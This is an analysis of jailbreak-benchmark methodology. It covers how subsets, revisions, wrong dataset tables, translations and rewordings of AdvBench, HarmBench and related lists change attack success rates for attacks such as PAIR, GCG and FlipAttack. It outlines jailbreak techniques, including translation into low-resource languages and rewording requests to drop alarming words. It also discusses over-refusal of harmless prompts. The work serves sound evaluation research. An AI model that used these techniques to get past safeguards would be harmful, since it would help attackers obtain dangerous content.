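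Near-duplicates are a bigger concern, because one AdvBench request in the first pool may resemble several in the test. For two of the three models, the method reduced unsafe outputs by a larger percentage on the out-of-distribution set than on the held-out prompts. This could mean that the out-of-distribution requests were fairly familiar, or just that they were easier to fix. Checking both pools together for duplicates would have removed exact copies but could have missed reworded requests.

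Judges can have the same problem. Souly and colleagues tuned a version of their judge on prompts from both StrongREJECT and HarmBench, so when it scores a HarmBench test, it has already been tuned on the requests. Xie and colleagues found that tuning the small model Mistral 7B on labeled responses raised its agreement with human labels from 54 to 81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. HarmBench's classifier scored 53 on the same responses. Xie and colleagues point out that the tuned judges were trained on labeled responses to every SORRY-Bench instruction. Some of their advantage probably comes from that overlap, and some from learning SORRY-Bench's definition of compliance.

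### Merging benchmarks into one list

Xin and colleagues merged prompts from five benchmarks for their 2025 study of content filters, removed the overlaps and kept 417 prompts. This prevents double counting to the extent that their duplicate check caught the repeats. The list is also long enough to give a fairly precise score, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for an attack that succeeds half the time.

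A list merged from five benchmarks is a new version, and its score is not comparable with a published score on any of the five. Another group that merged the same five with a stricter rule for duplicates would get a different list. The longest benchmark also dominates the merged score, whereas an average of separate scores gives a short benchmark too much influence.

A source label on each of the 417 prompts would avoid most of these difficulties. A prompt found in two benchmarks would need both labels. Researchers could then run the merged list once and score each benchmark's prompts separately, without testing the shared ones twice.

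## Revisions and copies that keep the original name

Revised benchmarks and copies mostly keep their original names, whereas a merged list usually gets a new name, or at least a sentence about where its prompts came from. Papers also mostly keep their titles when their results change between versions. Two people who look up the same result a year apart can therefore find different numbers but cite them the same way.

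### Adding and withdrawing items

HEx-PHI is a list of harmful instructions that researchers often use to check whether further training has weakened a model's refusals. It reportedly shrank from 330 instructions to 300 when its maintainers withdrew a category. SORRY-Bench also seems to have lost a category of ten instructions, since some papers still describe a version with 450 instructions instead of 440. XSTest now has 250 safe prompts, and it probably grew, if the stray mention of 200 in its paper comes from an earlier version.

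As with a subset, the score on the old list is a weighted average of the scores on the kept and the removed items. If a model's score on the removed items is unknown, its score on the old list could be anywhere in a range as wide as the removed items' share of that list. That range is about 9 percentage points for HEx-PHI and 2 for SORRY-Bench.

The old HEx-PHI score was probably near the bottom of that range, because models probably refuse nearly every request in a category extreme enough for maintainers to withdraw it. An attack that succeeds on half of the 300 remaining instructions would then have scored about 45% on the original 330. Comparing a new 50% with an old 45% would show a difference between two equally safe models.

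XSTest's range is wider because the additions make up a fifth of the list. Llama 2 fully refused 95 of the 250 safe prompts (38%). If 50 of the 250 were later additions, its refusal rate on the original 200 could have been anywhere from 22.5% to 47.5%.

Maintainers should remove requests that are illegal or unethical to distribute even as test items, even if this breaks comparisons with old results. They can still publish the date of the removal, the name of the category and the number of items, without the items themselves. If a paper reported a score for each category, readers can adjust its results by dropping the withdrawn category and averaging the rest. Additions are harder to adjust for, because nobody can work out how an old model would have answered a new prompt.

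### PAIR before and after JailbreakBench

The first page of the paper that introduced PAIR dates the original October 12, 2023 and the latest update July 18, 2024. In the first version, Chao and colleagues reported results on their 50 requests from AdvBench (Zou). The current version first presents results on the 100 harmful behaviors in JBB-Behaviors and has an AdvBench table in an appendix.

The table below compares the two sets of results. Its last column has the rates that the JailbreakBench team published for the same attacks on the same 100 behaviors.

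| Attack | Model | 50 AdvBench requests, PAIR paper (%) | JBB-Behaviors, PAIR paper (%) | JBB-Behaviors, JailbreakBench paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 100 | 88 | 69 |
| PAIR | Llama-2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 51 | 71 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62 | 48 | 34 |
| PAIR | Claude-1 | 6 | 3 | Not reported |
| PAIR | Claude-2 | 6 | 0 | Not reported |
| PAIR | Gemini | 72 | 73 | Not reported |
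| GCG | Vicuna | 98 | 56 | 80 |
| GCG | Llama-2 | 54 | 2 | 3 |

In the PAIR paper, PAIR's ASR is lower on JBB-Behaviors than on AdvBench for six of the seven models. GCG's ASR changes much more. On Llama-2, GCG beats PAIR by 44 points on AdvBench but loses to it by 2 on JBB-Behaviors, although the 2-point gap could easily be chance.

It would be wrong to put all of this down to the list, because several other things changed with it:

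- **The judge.** GPT-4 judged the responses in the first version, and Llama Guard judges them in the current one.
- **The attacking model.** PAIR uses a second language model to write its prompts. This was Vicuna at first and is now Mixtral.
- **The query limit.** It rose from 60 queries per request to 90.
- **The models under attack.** The current main results are for GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023 and January 2024, so neither can be the model in the October 2023 tests. Google released Gemini in December 2023, so somebody must have added or relabeled the Gemini column in the AdvBench table after the first version.

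The effect of one of these changes, the switch to a better attacking model, can be separated out. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna on JBB-Behaviors with Vicuna also writing the prompts, as in the AdvBench test, the ASR was 78% instead of 88%. The closest comparison between the two lists is therefore 100% on AdvBench against 78% on JBB-Behaviors, and the switch hid almost half of that 22-point drop.

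The judge may account for much of the rest. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 responses to AdvBench requests, using the majority vote of three experts as the standard. GPT-4 missed 7% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 16% of the other responses. Llama Guard missed 47% and wrongly flagged 7%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it raised few false alarms and anyone can download it to repeat the test. They accepted that it might lower every attack's score.

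If a share t of responses are real jailbreaks, a judge will report

reported ASR = t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false alarm rate

If GPT-4 as judge reports 62%, t is about 60%. Llama Guard would report about 35% for the same responses, 27 points lower with the same list and model. PAIR's actual drop when attacking GPT-4 was only 14 points. That makes sense because PAIR keeps trying until the judge marks a success or the queries run out, so a missed success often leads only to another attempt.

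The formula works surprisingly well for GCG on Vicuna. If every response were a real jailbreak, Llama Guard would confirm 53% of them, and the reported figure is 56%. The formula fails for GCG on Llama-2, where the change of judge should have lowered the ASR from 54% to about 30%, but it fell to 2%. The list or the attack setup must also have affected that result.

The last column of the table is further evidence that the list only partly explains the differences in results. Both papers use JBB-Behaviors, but on Vicuna, PAIR scores 32 points higher than GCG in one and 11 points lower in the other. Even within the PAIR paper, "PAIR on Vicuna, JBB-Behaviors" can refer to more than one result. The main table has 88%, while a later table that tests changes to PAIR's instructions has 93% for the default version with the same attacking model.

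#### Traces of the older results

The update also left some older claims in place. The paper's introduction describes PAIR as more than 250 times as efficient as GCG, with jailbreaks found within 20 queries. The appendix gives 5,120 queries per success for GCG on AdvBench, which is 256 times 20. The current main table gives about 256,000 queries for GCG, which would make the ratio nearly 13,000. The older figure is exactly a fiftieth of the newer one, so the first version may have divided the queries from a single run by all 50 requests.

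The title, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, also fits the older results better. PAIR's successful jailbreaks took fewer than 20 queries on average for five of the seven models on AdvBench, but for two of the six models it jailbroke on JBB-Behaviors.

Chao and colleagues handled the revision better than most, keeping results on both lists and labeling each one. The appendix table's main omission is the judge, so a reader of the current version would naturally assume that Llama Guard produced those scores too.

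### FlipAttack's changed scores

FlipAttack's headline numbers changed between versions of the paper, although both versions use all 520 requests in AdvBench (Zou) with GPT-4 as the judge. The first version, from October 2, 2024, reported an ASR of 98.85% on GPT-4 Turbo. The version that Liu and colleagues published at ICML 2025 reports 94.04%.

| Model | October 2024 (%) | ICML 2025 (%) | Change in successes, out of 520 |
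|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.81 | 88.65 | −32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.85 | 94.04 | −25 |
| GPT-4 | 89.42 | 86.73 | −14 |
| GPT-4o | 98.08 | 90.77 | −38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.35 | 61.92 | +3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.54 | 88.08 | +8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.27 | 27.50 | −4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 97.12 | 94.04 | −16 |
| *Average* | *81.80* | *78.97* | |

The drop is about four standard errors on GPT-4 Turbo and about five on GPT-4o, even if the two tests are treated as independent. Repeating the same test should not produce changes that large.

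Liu and colleagues also scored each response with a second, cruder judge, which checks for refusal phrases. Between the two versions, FlipAttack's scores on this check changed for all eight models, while all 120 scores for the 15 rival attacks stayed the same to two decimal places. A phrase check always gives the same result for the same text, and a new list of phrases would have changed the rivals' scores too if anyone had applied it to them. Liu and colleagues therefore almost certainly collected new responses to their own attack and kept the old results for the others.

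The eight new scores appear to come from a single new run. Each corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 520, which would be unlikely if they were averages over several runs.

The second run may have gone worse because the attack's own text changed, or because the companies updated a model without changing its name. A deliberate change of configuration seems less likely, since both versions describe the same configuration of the attack for each model. The researchers deserve some credit for reporting newer numbers that make their attack look weaker. If the runner-up's average was the same in both versions, FlipAttack's lead shrank from about 25 points to 22.

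Part of the paper seems not to have been revised. In a test of the attack's components, the ICML version reports 98.08% on GPT-4 Turbo and 88.85% on GPT-4 for the simplest form of FlipAttack. Both figures are higher than those in the main table, where Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate form. They would be unlikely to add components that make the attack worse, so the component test probably still has results from the earlier run.

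Even the first version gave two attack success rates for GPT-4 Turbo: 98.85% (514 successes) in its main table and 98.46% (512) in a table on defenses. With a protective instruction added, the attack succeeded 513 times, one fewer than in the main table and one more than in the defense table. On average across the eight models, the attack did slightly better with the defense in place, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the defense failed.

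Other papers have repeated the older scores. *Sugar-Coated Poison*, one of the two papers that scored the same attacks on 520 requests and on 50, uses the October 2024 results for FlipAttack. With the ICML results, FlipAttack's average over the five shared models would be 77.00% instead of 79.23%. FlipAttack would still rank second, but *Sugar-Coated Poison*'s lead over it would grow from 5.4 points to 7.7. The rise in FlipAttack's ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 86.54% on the 520 requests to 88.00% on the 50, would disappear.

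A citation rarely shows which version somebody used. The recommended citation in the FlipAttack repository is for the 2024 preprint and lists six authors, while the ICML record lists eight. A preprint normally keeps one identifier through all its revisions, so a reader who follows the citation will usually see the latest version and may conclude that 98.85% was misquoted.

### Code that reproduces the old numbers

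Published code should make it possible to settle such questions, but people copy code too. On GitHub, someone outside the project keeps a fork of Liu and colleagues' FlipAttack repository. The fork's description still reads "official source code". Its list of updates runs to May 1, 2025, when the ICML conference accepted the paper, and mentions no new results. The instructions still list 98.85% for GPT-4 Turbo and an average of 81.80%.

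A fork on GitHub picks up later changes to the original repository only when the fork's owner brings them in, so it can stay at an old version indefinitely. People using a search engine may well find the fork first.

The fork's quick-start section gives four commands for calculating FlipAttack's attack success rate. The instructions for entering API keys come only later, in a section on developing the attack further, so the quick-start commands seem to calculate the rate from saved results without contacting any model. If so, anyone who runs them will get exactly 98.85% and might reasonably believe they have reproduced the result, although they have only repeated the final calculation.

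As printed, each command for a real test covers only requests 0 to 10 of AdvBench, presumably to keep a trial run short. A user who forgets to change the second number will test about 10 requests instead of 520 and can still truthfully call the dataset AdvBench. With 10 requests, an attack whose true success rate is 94% has a 54% chance of a perfect score, and one whose true rate is 98.85% has an 89% chance, so a test of that length could hardly distinguish the paper's two versions.

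The command for GPT-4 also selects a different mode of the attack from the one that both versions of the paper describe for that model. Someone who follows the paper and someone who uses the code could therefore run different tests.

The ICML version of the paper refers to "GPT-4o" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", but the commands in the code specify dated releases, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620. Anyone investigating why the scores fell would want the same dates for the second run.

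Other copies also predate the revision. PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, added FlipAttack on October 12, 2024, ten days after the paper came out. Six days later, Liu and colleagues released a dataset of 45,000 attack samples on the eight models. Unless somebody has updated it, the dataset cannot contain the responses behind the ICML scores.

### A table for testing judges, loaded as a benchmark

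Many researchers now get benchmarks from a dataset hub, a site where anyone can upload a dataset and others can download it with one line of code. A dataset's page can hold several tables, often called configurations, and researchers have to specify the right one in that line. JailbreakBench's page has a table of behaviors and another, called "judge_comparison", for testing judges.

*DiffuGuard* (2025), a paper on the safety of diffusion language models, describes JBB-Behaviors as 100 harmful behaviors, but its code loads the judge_comparison table. The paper also describes AdvBench as 500 items, but the code loads a copy that a third party uploaded. The JBB-Behaviors discrepancy could matter a great deal, while the AdvBench one is probably minor.

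According to the JailbreakBench team, the judge_comparison table has 300 examples, 100 of which are harmless prompts from XSTest. The other 200 cannot all be different items from a list of 100 behaviors. The table also stores other models' responses, with experts' verdicts on them. Liu and colleagues, who used the table to compare judges, correctly describe it as a mix of harmful and benign pairs. The error rates they report for the three human labelers imply that the majority labeled 110 of the responses as jailbreaks and the other 190 as not jailbreaks.

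Loading this table does no harm if the code then throws out the harmless rows and any repeats. If it keeps all 300, the refusal rate becomes

refusal rate on the table = ⅔ × refusal rate on harmful prompts + ⅓ × refusal rate on harmless prompts

An ideal model, which refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, would score 66.7%, while a model that refuses everything would score 100%. A model that refused all the harmful prompts and 38% of the harmless ones, as Llama 2 did on the full XSTest, would score 79.3% and look safer than the ideal model.

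Scoring refusals over a table that mixes harmful and harmless prompts can reverse the ranking of two defenses. One defense might refuse 96% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones, while a second refuses 84% and 60%. The second lets through four times as many harmful prompts and refuses most of the harmless ones, yet it scores higher because it refuses 76% of all the prompts in the table, against 65% for the first.

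The effect on the ASR depends on the judge. For the first of those defenses, the true ASR is at most 4%. With a judge that counts every answer without a refusal as a success, the measured ASR would be 35%, almost nine times as high, because nearly all the harmless prompts get answers. A judge that counts only harmful answers would count none of these, so the measured ASR would be at most 8 in 300, or 2.7%, and the defense would look somewhat better than it is.

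Two tests of judges suggest that the first effect is real. Chao and colleagues tried a phrase check on 100 responses to AdvBench requests, and it wrongly flagged 23% of the responses that weren't jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues found that a similar check wrongly flagged 64.2% on the judge_comparison table, or 122 of the 190 non-jailbreaks. If it flagged all 100 harmless examples and 23% of the other 90, the total would be 121. The match is partly luck, since the two phrase lists differed, but the harmless prompts probably explain most of the increase. On this table, the phrase check agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while a judge that always answered "not a jailbreak" would have agreed 63% of the time.

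## Translated, reworded and illustrated versions

Revisions usually leave most of a benchmark's requests unchanged, but a translation or rewording replaces the text of every one. The new list still has the same number of items and, if all went well, the same goals, which is probably why people often keep the original name.

People translate harm benchmarks for two reasons. Some want to attack a model whose safety training was mostly in English. They machine-translate an English request, send it to the model and translate the answer back. Others want to measure how safe the model is for people who speak the other language.

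A bad translation means something different in each case. Suppose a program garbles half of the requests on a list, and the model complies with 40% of the intact requests and none of the garbled ones. The ASR is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0% = 20%

The 20% figure is right for the attack, because an attacker with the same program would fail just as often. But native speakers write their own requests, so 40% is the better estimate for them, and 20% makes the model look twice as safe as it is. Readers can't tell whether a paper's figure is the right one unless the paper states what the translations were for.

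### AdvBench in Zulu

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, studied translation as an attack. They used Google Translate to put all 520 AdvBench (Zou) requests into 12 languages and sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English, and human annotators labeled each one as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear.

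The table has the results for English and the four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. The last column leaves out the unclear answers.

| Language | Engaged (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) | Engaged, among clear answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 |
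| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Translating requests into Hmong is a less effective attack than translating them into Scots Gaelic, but GPT-4 seems less safe for Hmong speakers, because it refused only 24 of the 520 requests in Hmong, compared with 235 in Scots Gaelic. The last column is only a rough guide, since the requests that got clear answers may have been the easiest to translate. Yong and colleagues did not determine how many unclear answers came from mistranslated requests and how many from GPT-4's weak command of the language.

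The study's best-known result is an ASR of 79%, which counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages. The average ASR across those languages was 35%. If successes in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, so the extra attempts can account for the rise from 35% to 79%.

Yong and colleagues label the figure clearly, and it is a fair estimate for an attacker who can keep switching languages. But they also use it to argue that translation works as well as or better than other jailbreaks. The best older jailbreak they ran had an ASR of 55.8% with one attempt per request, slightly above the 53.1% for Zulu alone.

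*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) repeats the 79% figure without mentioning that it combines four languages. Readers could easily conclude that translating a request into any one rare language worked four times out of five.

### MultiJail and its second Kiswahili version

MultiJail, the dataset in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023), has 315 prompts, 300 of which come from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. Human translators put the prompts into nine languages, including Italian, Bengali and Kiswahili, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Deng and colleagues sent these translations to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without adding a jailbreak and called this the "unintentional" scenario. This scenario is closer to a test of what ordinary speakers of a language would encounter.

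MultiJail now has a second Kiswahili version. Human translators produced the first. For *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) used Google Translate to translate the dataset into Kiswahili, Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu. To filter out poor translations, they translated each prompt back into English and compared it with the original on three similarity measures. They kept only the 47 prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the language's average on all three.

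On these prompts, only DeepSeek's ASR exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The 2023 study reported 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili, and Marx and Dunaiski attribute the drop to better safeguards.

The two figures come from very different tests, although safeguards probably have improved. The models are different, and one list has 315 human translations while the other has about 47 machine translations that passed a strict filter. The 83.49% may also come from a scenario with an added jailbreak, since the name "unintentional" implies that there was also an intentional scenario. A reader who saw only "MultiJail, Kiswahili" beside both scores would attribute the whole gap to the models.

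### Human and machine translations of the same prompts

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compares MultiJail's human translations with machine translations of the same prompts. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, the attack success rate did not differ significantly between the two, though it was usually slightly higher for the machine translations. In Bengali, it was lower for the machine translations, but by less than 5 percentage points.

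This is good evidence that machine translation is adequate for widely used languages, but weaker evidence for rare ones, because Bengali is a fairly easy case. In Yong's test, only 6% of GPT-4's answers to Bengali requests were unclear, compared with about 66% for Hmong and Guarani. A 5-point gap can also matter when the ASR is low. GPT-4's ASR in Bengali was 13.3% in that test, so 5 points would be more than a third of it.

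Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages, partly because native speakers did better than machine translations in longer conversations. The native speakers corrected the opening prompt and then continued the conversation themselves.

| Language | Machine-translated conversations (%) | Human-led conversations (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
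| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| English (no translation) | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |

The English results undermine this argument. Success rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, and by an average of 11.5 points in the other four languages. Most of the gain could therefore come from people adapting to the model's replies. Better translation may also have helped, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

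### What a translation can change

A translated request can lose its harmful meaning. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes interpreted "script" in a request for a hacking program as the script of a play. An answer about the theater is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model would have refused the intended request.

The risk that translation changes a prompt's meaning depends on the language and the method. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) used Google Translate to put English prompts into 13 languages, with 572 harmful test prompts in each, and assumes that the meaning stays constant across them. That assumption is reasonable for German or Spanish but would be risky for Guarani. *Minionese* (2026) includes three versions that could each be called "translated". One translates the full prompt, another translates only the words that distinguish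 a harmful prompt from its harmless twin, and a third deliberately adds drift by translating each prompt into the target language, back into English and into the target language again.

Translating only part of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided requests from AdvBench and HarmBench into two phrases, one for what the user wants the model to produce and one for the harmful subject. They then translated either phrase, or both, into Chinese or Spanish. Mistral Small 4's refusal rates differed by 13.7 points depending on which phrase was in Spanish. For GPT-5.4-mini, the differences were under 2 points.

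Checking translations is worthwhile, but dropping the items that fail leaves a subset. Zhou, Yao and colleagues began with 300 harmful behaviors and analyzed the 190 that passed every check in all nine language combinations.

| Source | Sampled | Analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 69 | 56 |
| HarmBench, copyright | 45 | 0 |
| HarmBench, chemical and biological | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench, all other categories | 166 | 131 |

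All the copyright behaviors and most of the chemical and biological ones dropped out. Some of these losses came not from translation but from the language model that checked whether each version kept the original intent. It rejected 24 unaltered English copyright requests and often returned no verdict on chemical and biological ones, possibly because it was refusing to process them. The remaining 190 requests are fine for comparing languages with one another, but refusal rates on them can't be treated as refusal rates on AdvBench or HarmBench.

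Translation is an even bigger problem for XSTest, whose safe prompts are useful only if they look dangerous. "Kill a Python process" looks dangerous because of the verb. In a language where programmers "stop" or "end" a process, a correct translation would look harmless and test nothing. Zhou, Yao and colleagues sampled 100 harmless XSTest prompts, of which 50 reached the analysis.

### What the judge reads

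Translation also gives the judge more than one text to choose from. The judge's verdict in an English test is J(R, P), where R is the response and P is the original request. If T(P) is the translated request and B(R) is the response translated back into English, a researcher could use

J(R, P), J(R, T(P)) or J(B(R), P)

A judge given the original English request and a judge given its translation can score the same response differently. Suppose a translation turns a request for a hacking script into a request for a play, and the model writes the play. The judge with the English request will count this as a failure, while the judge with the translated request will find the answer on topic and might count it as a success. Translating the response back into English avoids the need for a judge who knows the language, but the second translation can introduce its own errors.

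Automatic judges may also be worse outside English. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a language model tested in Catalan, Spanish and English, describes harmful Catalan prompts that were mistakenly marked as safe and suggests that reliance on machine translation may be the cause. The report also infers from the unchanged mix of harm categories that translation preserved the prompts' meaning. This is weak evidence, since a request can become milder or vaguer without changing category.

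### Local versions and datasets written from scratch

An accurate translation can still be the wrong test for another country. Laws on drugs, weapons and political speech differ, so a request that a model should refuse in one place may be lawful in another. A translated list also lacks any local scams, slurs or conspiracy theories that were missing from the English original.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English prompts with direct translations and with versions adapted to the local culture. The localized versions exposed failures that direct translation missed, though the paper recommends localization for broader coverage rather than as a stronger attack. One of its test sets, HB-JB, has 300 HarmBench prompts per language, each inside a jailbreak. Localized HB-JB prompts differ from ordinary HarmBench prompts in language, local detail and the added jailbreak, so their shared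 origin is little reason to expect the attack success rates to agree.

The other solution is to write new prompts in the target language. Zaghouani and colleagues did this for Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. Their dataset has 2,951 short prompts in 11 categories, including family problems and academic pressure, which the usual English benchmarks largely neglect. Some prompts are written from the point of view of a vulnerable young person instead of a criminal, and a good answer to those may offer help without refusing. The dataset uses only standard Albanian, without dialect or slang, so it may miss some of the ways people phrase harmful requests.

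Each Albanian prompt in AlbanianLLMSafety comes with an English version from Google Translate, which Zaghouani and colleagues provide as a reading aid and did not systematically correct. This column could easily become a silent variant if someone who wants an English baseline runs it and reports the result as AlbanianLLMSafety. The English side of the comparison would then contain the translation errors.

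### Rewording the requests in English

Rewording a request, like translating it, may turn it into a different request. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, a language model removed alarming words from each request and often moved it to a fictional setting. The table shows the mean ASR across ten models before and after the rewording.

| Benchmark | Requests | Original (%) | Reworded once (%) | Reworded repeatedly (%) |
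|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (Zou) | 207 | 3.86 | 87.54 | 96.47, after three rounds |
| HarmBench, standard | 200 | 10.55 | 79.10 | 91.60, after five rounds |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54 | 88.06 | 97.95, after four rounds |

The single rewording better measures the effect of wording. In the repeated version, the program used its earlier failures to revise each failed request, so its results also include the benefit of several attempts.

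Other averages in circulation for the same experiment show a rise from 5.38% to 86.79% on AdvBench and from 13.79% to 79.83% on HarmBench. These almost certainly come from an earlier version with seven models, because the first seven models in the current tables have average starting rates of exactly 5.38% and 13.79%. Multiplying those models' average score for unsafe answers by their average score for practical ones also gives the two higher figures. *The AI Safety Illusion* (2026), a post in which Golchin and Wetter summarize the work, has another figure for HarmBench, about 81%, which is closer to the current average for unsafe answers (80.65%) than to the ASR. The differences are small, but somebody who found all three figures might think they came from three experiments.

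#### Do the reworded requests have the same goal?

Golchin and Wetter's judge scored each response against a description of the original harmful goal, so an answer to a request that had lost that goal should not count as a success. For reworded requests, but not the originals, the judge also had to find the answer practical enough to use in the real world. This extra condition made little difference on AdvBench, where 88.16% of the answers were unsafe and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical.

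Three experts also checked the judge on 100 responses, and it agreed with their majority verdict on safety 90% of the time. The check did not cover the rewritten requests. GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging, and might too readily rate its own rewrites as having kept their meaning.

An example from their post shows how rewording can change a request's meaning. The original request is for a tutorial on manipulating or tricking people into doing things they don't want to do. The suggested version replaces "manipulate" with "impact", drops "trick", and describes the actions as ones people "wouldn't typically choose on their own". A fitness coach or a charity fundraiser could sincerely ask for that. The new wording can still be read as harmful, but a model that refused every such request would refuse many harmless ones.

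Alarming words are often the best evidence of intent that a model has, so Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that models respond mainly to those words and not to malicious intent seems too strong. Still, their results show that a low ASR on AdvBench is weak evidence of how a model handles the same topics in less blatant language. A stronger test would give people only the reworded requests and ask what each one was for. It would also reword some harmless requests in the same way, to see whether the judge also finds harm in the answers to those.

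#### SneakyAdvBench

SneakyAdvBench, an earlier reworded version of AdvBench (Zou), gives a rough idea of how often rewording removes the harmful goal completely. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made it for *Who's asking?* because the models they studied refused everything in AdvBench and they wanted harder requests. They had one of Google's language models make each request less obvious while still asking for the same information. About 10% of the rewrites were no longer harmful. The researchers identified these with a language model and some manual correction, then used them as a comparison group.

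Even if a tenth of Golchin and Wetter's reworded AdvBench requests had become harmless and the judge had wrongly counted them all as successes, the ASR on the rest would still be about 86%, so a 10% loss would not explain their result. Partial softening, as in the tutorial example, is harder to rule out because it could affect many more requests without making any of them clearly harmless.

### AdvBench with pictures

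AdvBench-M adds images to AdvBench (Zou) for testing models that accept both pictures and text. If such a model has a higher ASR on AdvBench-M than a text-only model has on AdvBench, the cause could be the images or the choice of model. Running the same model on the same requests without the images would show how much the images matter. A third run with unrelated images would also be useful, because some models may refuse less whenever any picture is present.

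### What the scores can be compared with

It is safest to compare a changed version with the original text of the same items, using the same model, judge and number of attempts. The difference between the scores then measures the effect of the change. It does not show which score is "real", because the two versions are different ways of asking.

| Version | A sound comparison | A misleading comparison |
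|---|---|---|
| Machine translation as an attack | The same items in English, or another attack on those items | Safety for native speakers of the language |
| Checked human translation | The same items in other languages | A score on the full English list, if some items dropped out |
| Prompts written in the language | Other models on the same prompts | An ASR on AdvBench or HarmBench |
| Reworded requests | The same items in their original wording | A published score on the original benchmark |
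| Requests with images | The same requests without images, on the same model | A text-only model's score |

Comparing two languages also requires the same items in both. If a filter keeps 150 requests in Spanish and a different 150 in Zulu, some of the difference in ASR will come from the requests. Scoring both languages only on the items that passed the filter in both fixes this, but the resulting list is shorter and possibly easier.

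A dataset written in Albanian can't be matched this way with one written in English. If a model complies with 10% of the harmful requests in one and 20% in the other, the requests in the second may just be harder to refuse. Comparisons between models can still carry over. If one model does much better than another on both datasets, its advantage probably isn't limited to English.

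## What the cases do to comparisons between papers

Translated or reworded benchmarks are much easier to recognize than other changed versions, because researchers usually describe the change. The table compares the main cases. Some of the effects are calculated rather than measured, because nobody has published results for both versions.

| Divergence | Example | Can readers tell from the paper? | What it moves | Size of the effect |
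|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation after a name collision | AdvBench (Zou) credited to Chen's 2022 paper | Usually, from the number and description of the requests | Nothing, if the researchers used the right data | No known effect on scores |
| Unofficial subset | 50 AdvBench requests instead of 520 | The number, yes; which 50, often not | ASR and close rankings | Under 14 points for 13 earlier attacks, 23 for a newer one; 8 of 105 pairs of attacks changed order |
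| Official subset | 200 standard HarmBench behaviors instead of all 400 text behaviors | If the paper gives a count; sometimes from the percentages | ASR and rankings | Up 24 points for one model, down 13 for another |
| Recombination | Borrowed and original behaviors in JailbreakBench | From the dataset, which labels its sources | ASR | 10 points overall, 24 at most |
| Revised benchmark | HEx-PHI with 330 or 300 instructions | From the item count | ASR and refusal rate | Up to 9 points (calculated) |
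| Revised results | FlipAttack in 2024 and 2025 | Only by comparing versions of the paper | ASR | Up to 7 points |
| Wrong table loaded | JailbreakBench's table for testing judges | Only from the code | Refusal rate, ASR and rankings | An ideal model refuses 67% instead of 100% (calculated) |
| New translation under the old name | MultiJail in Kiswahili | Yes, from the methods section | ASR | 83% against 13%, but on different models |
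| Translation as an attack | AdvBench in Zulu | Yes | ASR | From 1% to 53% |
| Rewording | AdvBench without alarming words | Yes | ASR | From 4% to 88% |

The largest effects are in the rows where readers can see the change. Hidden changes may also be large, but nobody can measure one before finding it. The effect sizes are not typical values, since most come from one or two papers and several are the largest gap in a set.

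### How often this happens

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many papers test on an altered or unidentified version of a harm benchmark. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 items and find that many papers document the selection poorly, but they don't estimate what share of papers use such versions. They also argue that small selections increase the field's total spending on computing, because the next group has to rerun every rival attack on its own list.

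The nearest thing to a count is a survey in *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) of the datasets used in 37 jailbreak studies that had many citations or appeared at leading venues. At least 23 of the studies used AdvBench (Zou), and the survey marks nine of these as using subsets, seven of them with 50 requests. The total is at least 11, or nearly half of the 23, because the survey doesn't mark PAIR, which Chao and colleagues tested on 50 AdvBench requests, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues tested on selections of 100 and 388. The survey doesn't record how anyone chose the requests, so it can't show how many of the selections a reader could rebuild.

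The survey is a third documented case of the wrong AdvBench citation. In one sentence, Huang and colleagues cite Chen's 2022 paper for the dataset and Zou's 2023 paper for a common way of judging responses, but both come from Zou's paper.

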